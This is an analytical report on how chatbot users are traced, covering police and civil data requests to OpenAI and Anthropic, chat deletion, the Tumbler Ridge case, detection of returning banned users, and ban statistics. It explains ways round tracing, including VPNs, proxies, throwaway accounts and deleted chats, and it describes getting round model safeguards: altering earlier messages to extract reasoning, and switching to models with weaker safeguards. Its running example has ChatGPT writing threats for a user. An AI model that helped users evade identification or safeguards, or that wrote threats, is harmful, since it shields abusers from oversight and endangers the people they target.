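If Ruth had never signed in, there would be no Frank account to ask about. OpenAI's policy requires government requests to "unambiguously identify" the account, and it is unclear how OpenAI would handle a request that gave only an IP address and a time. In its instructions for civil cases, OpenAI (2026) warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, IP address, postal address or phone number alone.

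A VPN can stop the trace even when every company cooperates. One VPN company's transparency report for April to June 2025 lists six subpoenas and two warrants, and the company produced no logs in response to any of them.

Requests that cross borders take longer. Ruth's bakery was in Hull, so British police would probably handle her case and would need data from an American company. OpenAI sometimes answers foreign requests directly if they are valid in the requesting country and consistent with US law and human rights standards. Otherwise the police have to make the request under a treaty, which often takes months. Since 2022, an agreement with the United States has also let British authorities send orders for data about serious crimes directly to American companies. If Ruth lived in France, the police would have to approach OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which normally requires an order from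 an Irish court.

### Starting from a known prompt

Police sometimes know what a person typed but not which account they used. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known US warrant in which investigators asked OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. Homeland Security agents had been looking since 2019 for someone who ran child abuse sites on the dark web. The suspect told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and pasted in some of his chats. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In another, ChatGPT wrote a poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump.

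The warrant covered the account behind those exchanges, including the user's other chats, name, address and payment data. OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) credits the request with helping to solve the case. However, heise's *Precedent* reports that the agents did not need OpenAI's data, because the man had revealed enough to be identified in his conversations with the undercover agent. He had mentioned living in Germany for seven years and his father's service in Afghanistan. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* adds that military recruiters confirmed details he had given about his weight and his attempt to enlist.

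The case is evidence that OpenAI can search for a chat, but weaker evidence that such a search can find an unknown person. It matters for Ruth because ChatGPT wrote the threats that her former partner received. If the police gave OpenAI the exact text, OpenAI might be able to find the chat that produced it, unless Ruth had rewritten the messages or deleted the chat. If she had used a proxy, the search would lead only to the proxy.

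A distinctive message of several paragraphs should match one account, while a common question could match thousands. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) considers the Homeland Security request properly limited, because it gave one prompt and two long answers and there was good reason to suspect whoever had typed the prompt. She worries about later requests for everyone who asked about a topic such as abortion or a protest. OpenAI's rule that a request must clearly identify an account seems to exclude such broad requests, but the company could change the rule.

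Google's experience suggests that such requests can multiply quickly. After it began answering warrants that sought data on every phone that had been near a crime scene, such warrants grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants it received. Google later changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with them.

In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining this kind of location data is a search under the Fourth Amendment, so the police need a warrant. According to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), the court did not decide whether a warrant is lawful if it starts from what people did or typed instead of from a suspect.

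### What deleting a chat achieves

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the meeting Abdalla describes that investigators can get only what the provider still has and can connect to a user. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* reports that OpenAI keeps chats on personal accounts until the user deletes them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic normally erase deleted chats within 30 days.

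If Ruth deletes her chat on 1 March, a preservation request on 20 March might still save it, but one on 20 April would probably be too late. The police would have about as long to save a temporary chat, which is deleted automatically. In either case, OpenAI would still have the account's email address and payment records, so the police could identify its owner even if they couldn't read what she had asked.

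Deletion requests remove many records before anyone tries to obtain them. According to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), the company received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024 and completed 739,248 of them in whole or in part.

A court can suspend deletion for reasons unrelated to the user. In May 2025, a judge hearing the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used its articles. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September, but the newspaper still wanted the company to keep some data from April to September. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

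If an American deleted a chat in May 2025 and expected it to be gone by the end of June, OpenAI could still have had it months later. During that time, investigators with a warrant could in principle have obtained it too.

OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) reports that the newspaper demanded 20 million conversations. The court ordered OpenAI to hand them over with identifying details removed. The newspaper wasn't trying to find out who the users were, but removing names and phone numbers still leaves facts about jobs, illnesses and families, which AI agents have used to identify people in other collections.

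### Chats as evidence in criminal cases

Police often read a suspect's chats without asking the provider for them. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years, and many of the logs came from the users' devices. Michael Price, of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told them that most people agree when the police ask to look through their phone, although they can generally refuse unless the police have a warrant.

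Police suspected a student in Missouri of damaging 17 cars. On the night of the incident, he had asked ChatGPT about smashing several cars, and he later added, "Is there any way they could know it was me". He pleaded guilty to felony property damage, and a judge gave him five years' probation.

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, asked Claude about possible defences after learning that he was under investigation for fraud. Prosecutors obtained the conversations from his devices under a warrant. Heppner argued that the conversations were privileged, like those with a lawyer. In February 2026, a federal judge disagreed, because Claude isn't a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked him to consult it.

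Chats on someone's own phone are also better evidence of who typed them than a provider's records, which show only the account. In both these cases, though, the police already had a suspect. The clearest exception among the cases is a Florida man who had sent his ex-girlfriend anonymous texts and told ChatGPT about plans to kill her. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he pleaded guilty in August.

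Ruth's case would probably begin with the email account or phone she used to send the threats, much as the FBI began with the Apple address. Her chats would matter later, as evidence that she wanted to frighten him.

### When the victim sues

The police may not investigate a few unpleasant messages, but Ruth's former partner could sue. In the United States, a person can sue an unknown defendant as "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena companies that may know the defendant's name. He would then have to make the same series of requests as the police, at his own expense.

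OpenAI accepts a civil subpoena only if one of two California courts issued it, or if a court elsewhere issued it and a California court has adopted it. The request should include something that identifies the account, such as an email address. The former partner has the threats but probably not the email address behind the Frank account, so his request might fail at this step. If the internet provider is a cable company, he also needs a court order, and the company must notify the customer before revealing their name.

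A litigant would have even more trouble getting the chats. US courts have generally read the Stored Communications Act as preventing a provider from giving a customer's messages to someone else's lawyers without the customer's consent. Litigants therefore usually demand chats from the person who wrote them. OpenAI may refuse a litigant's request for information about an opponent until the litigant has tried to get it from the opponent. In one Michigan case, a tyre salesman's lawyer offered a full search of the salesman's devices. The salesman's former employer found that he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover a deleted email, and the judge ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees for withholding information.

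The courts have not settled how far chats are protected in lawsuits. NAAG (2026), the association of US state attorneys general, contrasts Heppner's case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court refused to make a woman hand over ChatGPT logs she had created while preparing her own lawsuit. However, Lee (2026) reports in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that a federal judge refused to keep the Tumbler Ridge school shooter's chats sealed in lawsuits against OpenAI, although the company cited the Stored Communications Act.

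OpenAI notifies users before it gives their data to a government, unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency. If a court has ordered it not to tell them, it notifies them once the order expires. It also notifies users about civil requests where this is legally possible and appropriate. Notice gives the user time to challenge the request, though it may give a guilty user time to destroy evidence elsewhere. If Ruth registered Frank with a mailbox she never opens, she may not see the notice.

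### How often governments ask

Every six months, OpenAI publishes the number of government requests it has received. Non-content requests are for account details, such as a name or payment record, while content requests are for the user's chats. The figures below come from its reports for late 2024 and 2025 and from its *Trust & transparency*.

| Requests received | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
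|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 71 | 309 | 794 |

Requests to OpenAI for user data rose from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 309 in the second half of 2025, then more than doubled again by the first half of 2026. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 54 of the late 2024 requests (76%) and 209 of the late 2025 requests (68%). In late 2025, the police obtained data through 83% of their content requests, 65% of their non-content requests and only one of their ten emergency requests. OpenAI doesn't separate requests that it refused from those for which it had no data.

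Anthropic receives far fewer requests, and had none in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two content requests and 20 non-content requests, covering up to 63 accounts, and provided data in response to nine of the 22. It also received seven preservation requests.

Excluding national security requests, OpenAI disclosed data on at most 392 accounts in the second half of 2025, when about 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. That is roughly one account for every two million weekly users. National security requests, which US law allows companies to report only in broad ranges, could have affected up to 249 more accounts.

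Most users have done nothing the police would want to investigate, so this doesn't measure a criminal's chance of being traced. Nobody knows how many users commit crimes with a chatbot. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 alone, which gives a rough idea of how seldom breaking its rules leads to a government request. Many of those users, though, probably broke the rules without committing a crime.

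The counts also leave out civil subpoenas, chats that police find on a suspect's phone, and cases that begin with a report from the company, such as one of the 126,597 that OpenAI sent to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. Police who trace a threat through an email host may never discover that a chatbot wrote it. Even so, requests to OpenAI would have to grow about 200-fold from their level in late 2025 to reach one in 10,000 weekly users every six months.

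The evidence that traces usually succeed once attempted is weaker. OpenAI answers most requests, but it counts a disclosure even when the only name it supplies is "Frank". Investigators also tend to ask about accounts they have already found, and failed traces rarely reach court, where journalists might hear about them. An ordinary user who pays by card or connects from home is probably easy to trace. For anyone to identify Ruth, her former partner must first report the messages and a police officer must think them worth several requests.

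## Detecting banned users who return

A provider can also contact the police without waiting for a victim to complain. In June 2025, OpenAI considered reporting a ChatGPT user, decided against it and closed the account. The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at the local secondary school before killing herself.

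After the police named her, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

### What OpenAI saw and missed

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that an automated system had detected the first account and that human reviewers had then examined it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, OpenAI closed the account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". It did not contact the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

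Some staff may have disagreed. People suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). No court has tested that claim.

OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, and O'Leary acknowledged that the system had missed this one. She did not explain why, or say whether the second account's chats had triggered any warning. OpenAI gave the account to the police after finding it.

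Finding the account was much easier after the shooting, because OpenAI could look for one person whose name it knew. Before then, it would have had to compare every new account with every banned one.

Recognising her earlier would not necessarily have prevented the killings, since OpenAI might just have closed her second account too. But it could have changed how reviewers read her messages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) notes that a message may look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern across conversations. Reviewers can't see such a pattern if some of it is in an account that nobody has linked to the first.

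### When OpenAI tells the police

According to Geist (2026), *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, OpenAI's standard for contacting the police in 2025 was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The April 2026 version is almost the same but omits "serious physical".

The main change is that OpenAI now accepts that someone may be about to commit violence even if they never tell ChatGPT whom they will attack, how or when. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new approach OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June 2025.

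She dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", but OpenAI did not tell Global News exactly when the new rules took effect. If they took effect before the killings, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already closed. In March, Solomon similarly asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

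AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) cites reports in the Wall Street Journal and The Verge that OpenAI employees had warned about the company's failure to report violent threats.

A lower threshold would probably catch more people planning violence, but it would also send the police to more people who were writing fiction, venting or describing an intrusive thought. Geist, a Canadian law professor, would rather require AI companies to be more transparent than require them to report users. O'Leary promised to work on transparency about police referrals, but OpenAI does not appear to publish how many users it reports for threatening violence.

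A report to the police is also only as useful as its account details. If OpenAI had reported Frank, the police would still have had to find Ruth. Her threats might not have met the standard anyway, because she wanted to frighten her former partner and had no plan to attack him.

### Lawsuits and a Canadian bill

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said after the letter that AI companies could not be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds. He called for a national minimum standard, CP24 reported.

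Canada's federal government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, on 10 June. It would block children under 16 from social media and require chatbot companies to act "responsibly". The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that it would also set up crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. The government has yet to decide details that may determine whether these protocols would oblige a company to call the police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. CIPPIC, an internet law clinic, warns that restricting access does not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour by a user of any age.

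In the spring, Sam Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in California from bereaved families, survivors, the school district and the provincial government. In its claim, filed in September, the province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

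OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The families replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. On 18 November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech.

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, bases his argument for such a duty on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. A therapist also normally knows who the patient is, while a chatbot provider may know only an email address.

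The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. On 3 December, the judge ordered that Van Rootselaar's chats be released on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The chats may show what information OpenAI's reviewers had in June 2025.

### Matching a new account to a banned one

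When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. To do either, it has to decide whether two accounts belong to the same person.

| What the accounts share | Who else could produce the match | Evidence about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number or email address | A relative who lent the number, or its next owner | No public error rate |
| Payment card | A partner or colleague using the same card | No public error rate |
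| Device | Another member of the household, or someone with an identical phone | Depends on how many people use the service |
| Network | Anyone in the same home, school or office, or on the same mobile carrier | One method linked accounts with over 85% accuracy |
| Behaviour | Someone with the same job, illness or interests | In a simulation with general chats, a provider recognised up to 10% of known users while wrongly matching 10% of strangers |

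A shared phone number is strong evidence that two accounts belong to the same person, because few people use the same number. But if Ruth had registered with her sister's number before OpenAI banned her, and her sister later registered with it too, OpenAI might wrongly conclude that Ruth had returned.

A site can link two accounts used on the same device even if the user gives completely different details for each. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, explains that a site may recognise an anonymous visitor by matching their browser fingerprint to a known user's. Large services generally combine fingerprints with behavioural data and limits on how quickly people can act.

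*User Identity Linkage on Social Networks* (2024) reports an accuracy of 85% for a method that links accounts using only IP addresses and the times when people are online. That figure doesn't measure how often the method wrongly links the accounts of two different people. This error rate matters most to a provider, because almost all the pairs of accounts it compares will belong to different people.

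Behaviour can be distinctive if the provider has enough data on it. *You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) examines how to detect when someone else is using a player's account in an online team game. It describes each player's habits with 12 numbers, such as how varied their choice of characters is. Among the representative distances it reports between samples of play, the largest within one account was 3.3, and the smallest between different accounts was 4.5. Individual players may still overlap, and a new chatbot account has no comparable history.

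Combining signals usually reduces mistakes, but it helps much less within a family. Ruth's son could match her laptop, network and card, so adding more signals of this kind would make a provider more confident that the two were the same person.

Schools create a similar problem. If a provider bans one pupil, hundreds of classmates may use identical laptops on the same network.

### Why most flags can be wrong

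Even an accurate detector can flag more innocent people than banned ones if few of the people signing up are banned. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 sign-ups, of which 10,000 come from returning banned users. Its detector catches 80% of those 10,000 but wrongly flags 1% of the other sign-ups. These figures and the others in the table below are invented.

| Returning users | Share caught | Innocent people wrongly flagged | Caught | Missed | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
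|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80% | 1% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 1% | 800 | 200 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.1% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 990 | 83% |

In the first row, the detector flags 17,900 accounts, of which 8,000 belong to returning banned users and 9,900 to newcomers the provider has never banned. If the provider closed every flagged account automatically, it would shut out all 9,900 newcomers. In the second row, the detector works equally well, but 93% of its flags are wrong because only a tenth as many banned users return.

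The provider can require stronger evidence before flagging a user, as in the third row. Most of its flags are then correct, but it misses half of the returning users.

It could also have staff check every flag. At ten minutes each, the 17,900 flags in the first row would take nearly 3,000 hours. The reviewers might also have to read private chats to decide whether two accounts had the same owner, and in most cases the flagged user would be innocent.

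Even limiting false flags to 1% of newcomers requires extremely accurate matching if a provider has banned many accounts. If it compares each new account with *N* banned accounts, and each comparison wrongly finds a match with probability *f*, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ, assuming independent errors. With 10 million banned accounts, keeping that chance to 1% requires an *f* of about one in a billion.

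O'Leary promised to "prioritize identifying the highest risk offenders", which would reduce the number of comparisons. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million banned accounts were closed for violence, and their owners return at the same rate as other banned users. Then ten of the million sign-ups would come from these people. The detector would catch eight of them and wrongly flag about ten innocent people.

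Even then, fewer than half of the flags would be right, but there would be only 18 of them, so the provider could have trained staff examine each one carefully. It would also have a much better reason to read the chats. It would still miss two of the ten people.

### What Wikipedia's banned editors did

Providers do not publish how many banned users return, so the best measurements come from other services. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, used Wikipedia's records of people whom moderators had caught using several accounts. They identified 8,551 pairs of accounts in which a person or organisation opened the second after the first was banned, counting only the earliest pair for each.

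Half of the new accounts were opened within five days of the ban, although some people waited far longer. The new accounts typically lasted three and a half days before moderators banned them too, compared with 18 days for the originals, but 31.8% lasted longer than the accounts they replaced.

The researchers trained simple statistical models on the timing of accounts, the pages people edited and the words they used. They designed one model to distinguish returning users from ordinary newcomers after only three edits. It scored 0.85 on a measure called AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Given a random returning user and a random ordinary newcomer, the model rates the returning user as more suspicious 85% of the time.

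That is a good result for three edits but hard to act on, because on average about 15% of ordinary newcomers looked more suspicious than a given returning user. Among the million sign-ups in the earlier example, that would be more than 145,000 innocent people.

Another model started with an account already known to belong to a returning user and ranked candidates for that user's banned account. The right account was in the top five 99% of the time, and usually first. However, there were only about 50 candidates, and they always included the right one. A chatbot provider may have millions of candidates and doesn't know in advance which newcomers are returning.

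The Wikipedia data also include only people whom moderators caught. They leave out anyone who returned unnoticed or came back and behaved well, so the study can't show what share of banned users return. Niverthi and colleagues cite a 2020 Reddit figure that the site's moderators identified only 10% of ban evaders. Those moderators are mostly volunteers with much less data than Reddit itself has.

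In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) tried to recognise people by the short comments they attach to their edits. They studied people who ran several accounts at the same time, which differs slightly from returning after a ban. They first trained their system on about 12,000 past investigations. For each new case, they trained it further on one account's edits, then used it to try to distinguish edits the same person made from other accounts from edits made by strangers.

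The system found 71% of the edits made by the people under investigation, and 69% of the edits it flagged were theirs. About a third of the edits in the data came from these people, whereas returning banned users would make up a far smaller share of a provider's new users. The results imply that the system wrongly flagged roughly 16% of other people's edits. If only 1% of the edits had come from the people under investigation, about 4% of its flags would have been right. Considering many edits from an account together should give better results than judging each one separately.

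Both research teams warn against relying on such tools alone. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that their system can't replace human investigators, and note that some Wikipedia editors keep a second account for their own safety. Niverthi and colleagues say moderators shouldn't punish someone merely on suspicion of evading a ban. A chatbot user may also have a harmless reason for a second account, such as keeping questions about an illness away from work.

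### One person and an organised group

The day before O'Leary's letter, OpenAI published a report on organised misuse of ChatGPT. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), the company had closed accounts with ties to the Chinese police and accounts belonging to romance scammers and influence operations, one of which tried to discredit Japan's prime minister. OpenAI had detected these accounts but missed one teenager's second account.

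An organised group usually needs many accounts, and each one gives the provider another chance to detect the group. Suppose a provider has a 5% chance of recognising any one account as belonging to a banned user. It would probably miss a person with one new account. If a group had 50 accounts and the chances were independent, the provider would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of recognising at least one. Investigators could then look for other accounts that resembled it.

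Groups also tend to reuse accounts. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) tests a method for finding fake activity in Amazon reviews. The method first looks for unusual patterns in the reviews as a whole, then for accounts that repeatedly appear where those patterns occur. According to the paper, it may fail against a one-off attack. A lone person's few conversations with a chatbot also would not noticeably change its overall traffic pattern.

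A group's activities elsewhere can provide more evidence. Some of the accounts in OpenAI's February report belonged to people who also used social media to pose as a dating agency, law firms or US officials. Other companies and the victims could see that activity. But a lone person planning violence may tell nobody except the chatbot.

However, finding a group doesn't necessarily stop it. In the distillation cases, the reseller networks replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. An organisation with staff and a budget can treat closed accounts as a running cost, but the provider still benefits from knowing who is behind the accounts and how those people work.

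Threat reports describe only the groups a company has found, so they can't show how often banned groups return unnoticed. Gizmodo reported in autumn 2025 that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. That count doesn't show how many were old groups with new accounts, or how many networks OpenAI had missed.

Like any lone user, Ruth would be hard to detect. If OpenAI banned Frank and she came back for one evening, there would be no network of accounts to investigate, so OpenAI would have to recognise her from her details, device or connection, or notice what she was asking for.

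## What a banned user loses

A ban is the heaviest penalty a chatbot provider can impose by itself, and the provider doesn't need to know the user's name to impose it. But if OpenAI recognised Ruth and closed her account again, she might not care. How much a ban hurts her depends on what she kept in the account and how easily she can replace it.

### How many accounts Anthropic bans

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and more than ten times as many in the first half of 2026. The company also publishes how many banned users appeal and how many bans it reverses.

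| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals as a share of bans | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

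Anthropic gives no reason for the nearly eightfold jump in bans between the last two periods. For early 2025, it mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy. For later periods, it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported regions, so the earlier totals may leave out some kinds of ban. This change can't explain the latest jump, because Anthropic already used the broader wording for late 2025.

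Resellers are a more likely cause of the increase. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes proxy services that create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. Anthropic often removes such accounts through broad abuse detection, without investigating each one. But the distillation campaigns for which it has published account numbers this year involved only about 56,000 accounts, or half a percent of 11.4 million. Most of the increase must have come from the resellers' other customers or from something else.

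The share of appeals that succeeded also tripled. Anthropic may have banned more innocent people as it banned more accounts in bulk, or it may have become more generous in reviewing appeals.

The 3.3% success rate for late 2025 is the share of appeals that succeeded (1,700 of 52,000), not the share of Anthropic's bans that were mistakes. If the company reversed every wrongful ban and no others, only 0.12% of its bans were wrong. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, about 47,000 bans were wrong. The true number could be higher still, since people may not bother to appeal the loss of a nearly empty account, and Anthropic may reject some valid appeals.

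The totals are an even poorer guide to how many people lost access. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If 60 networks of that size held 1.2 million of the 1.45 million accounts banned in late 2025, only 250,000 belonged to anyone else. If all 52,000 appeals came from that group, about a fifth of its bans were appealed, compared with 3.6% of all bans. But a single pooled account may have had fifty users, so the totals could also undercount the people affected.

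Other chatbot providers publish little comparable data. OpenAI has closed between several thousand and tens of thousands of linked accounts in a week. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reports that Google banned hundreds of paying subscribers for using an outside tool called OpenClaw. Social networks have reported far larger totals. Facebook disabled about 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019, nearly as many as the 2.4 billion people who used it each month.

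Some of Anthropic's rule-breakers were paying customers rather than people with throwaway accounts. In an October 2026 stock market filing, the company estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth*, 2026). Enforcing the rules therefore costs Anthropic money too.

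### When a ban deters

Suppose a user would gain *G* by breaking the rules once. The provider would catch and ban them with probability *p*, and they would then lose *L*. If they care only about these gains and losses, the risk of a ban deters them when *pL* > *G*.

Suppose Ruth values ChatGPT's help with her threats at $10. The table compares what she would lose if she were banned from a throwaway free account and from a paid account she had used for five years. The amounts are invented, and no ChatGPT account is five years old yet, because the service opened in November 2022.

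| What she would lose | Throwaway free account | Five-year paid account |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of opening another account | $2 | $2 |
| Rest of the month's subscription | $0 | $10 |
| Unused credits | $0 | $40 |
| Saved chats and notes | $0 | $250 |
| Ten hours rebuilding the chatbot's memory of her and her settings | $0 | $200 |
| Total | $2 | $502 |
| Chance of being caught that would deter her | None is high enough | 2% |

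Losing the throwaway account would cost the user about $2, counting a few minutes of her time and perhaps a phone verification, which can cost less than a dollar. That is less than the $10 she gains, even if OpenAI were certain to catch her. Losing the paid account would cost her $502, so a 2% chance of losing it is enough to outweigh the gain.

Ruth also keeps whatever ChatGPT wrote before the ban. If ChatGPT had refused to write the threats, she would have gained nothing, no matter how little she valued the account.

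Someone with a valuable account can protect it by opening a throwaway for the harmful request, unless the provider links the two. Suppose the provider catches half of all such requests. Each time, it closes the throwaway, worth $2, and has a probability *q* of linking it to the paid account, worth $500, and closing that too. The expected loss is then 0.5 × (2 + 500*q*) dollars, which exceeds $10 if *q* is above 3.6%. So even fairly unreliable linking could deter the owner of a valuable account. But the owner has to believe in the risk, and OpenAI doesn't publish how often it catches people or links their accounts.

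### Why new accounts get less trust

If people can easily replace their accounts, a provider can make a banned user lose more by giving new accounts fewer privileges than old ones. The economic argument for this comes from *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick.

In one model, many players meet a random partner in each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. A player gains more in that round by cheating, but two players who cooperate do better than two who cheat. Players can see how a partner has behaved under the partner's current name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

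If everyone trusted newcomers, a player could cheat, then escape their bad reputation by changing names and returning in the next round. Cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly at first, because a cheater who changes names has to go through that treatment again. This deters cheating if a player would lose more from the bad treatment than they would gain by cheating. Friedman and Resnick call going through this treatment "paying dues". Honest newcomers have to do it too.

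Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement in their model can produce much more cooperation, assuming there are many players, and players eventually leave and sometimes make mistakes. An entry fee would let players trust newcomers immediately, but it would exclude people for whom joining isn't worth the price.

A chatbot provider can limit new accounts to fewer messages or weaker features. Since releasing Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic has stopped new developer accounts from altering the messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Altering them is a common way to make the model reveal that reasoning. For biology research that could also help someone make weapons, Anthropic expects to need "account and institutional signals" to decide whom to trust.

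Suppose a provider withholds image generation from free accounts for their first 30 days, and a user values it at 50 cents a day. Losing an established free account would then cost that user $17 instead of $2. This would deter someone who stood to gain $10 if the chance of being caught were above 59%. It wouldn't deter Ruth, who wants only text and can get it from a new account on the first day.

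Resellers can also let accounts age before selling them, so that buyers skip the waiting period. In the DomainTools price survey, an older X account cost $11 more than a new one. A provider can raise that premium by lengthening the waiting period, but every honest newcomer would also have to wait longer.

### Where a banned user can go

A banned user also loses less if another chatbot can do the job nearly as well. If Claude is worth $300 a month to a programmer and the next best assistant would be worth $250, the ban costs the programmer $50 a month once they have switched.

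Someone banned from ChatGPT can open a Claude or Gemini account the same evening. No large provider is publicly known to share lists of banned consumers, although providers do exchange information about organised groups. OpenAI shared technical indicators with industry partners after disabling accounts that hackers had used to study networks and develop malware. Anthropic alerted other AI companies to a Chinese app studio that had used several companies' models to run fake dating profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of the studio's AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people.

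Such indicators are typically internet addresses, domain names and other traces of a group's equipment. They would do little to help Anthropic recognise Ruth if she switched from ChatGPT using her own laptop. A shared list of banned people could make a ban much harsher, but anyone banned by mistake would lose access to every participating chatbot at once.

People who have other options may switch to another model before they are banned. Staff at the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's computer security abilities, and Anthropic reports that they gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

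Open-weight models are harder still to withhold, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computer without an account that could be banned. The largest models need expensive hardware, but a small one that runs on a laptop could write Ruth's few paragraphs. A software developer who relies on the strongest models would find them harder to replace.

### Mistakes and unexplained closures

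Some people lose their accounts without breaking any rule. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI began investigating login problems, and within two hours it acknowledged that it had incorrectly suspended some accounts, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026). OpenAI restored access and then had to repair the affected subscriptions and credits. Later that month, it wrongly cancelled a small number of subscriptions and fixed the problem in about ten hours, according to OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026).

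OpenAI noticed and fixed these technical faults within a day. It can take much longer to correct a misjudgement about what a user is doing. On 23 October, it banned a security researcher, who posts as @log4j, for "Cyber Abuse", two days after he published his analysis of the software in his own Samsung television. He had about $500 in the account and said he had never used OpenAI's models to find malicious vulnerabilities or build attack tools. On 3 November, he posted an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored it, according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026).

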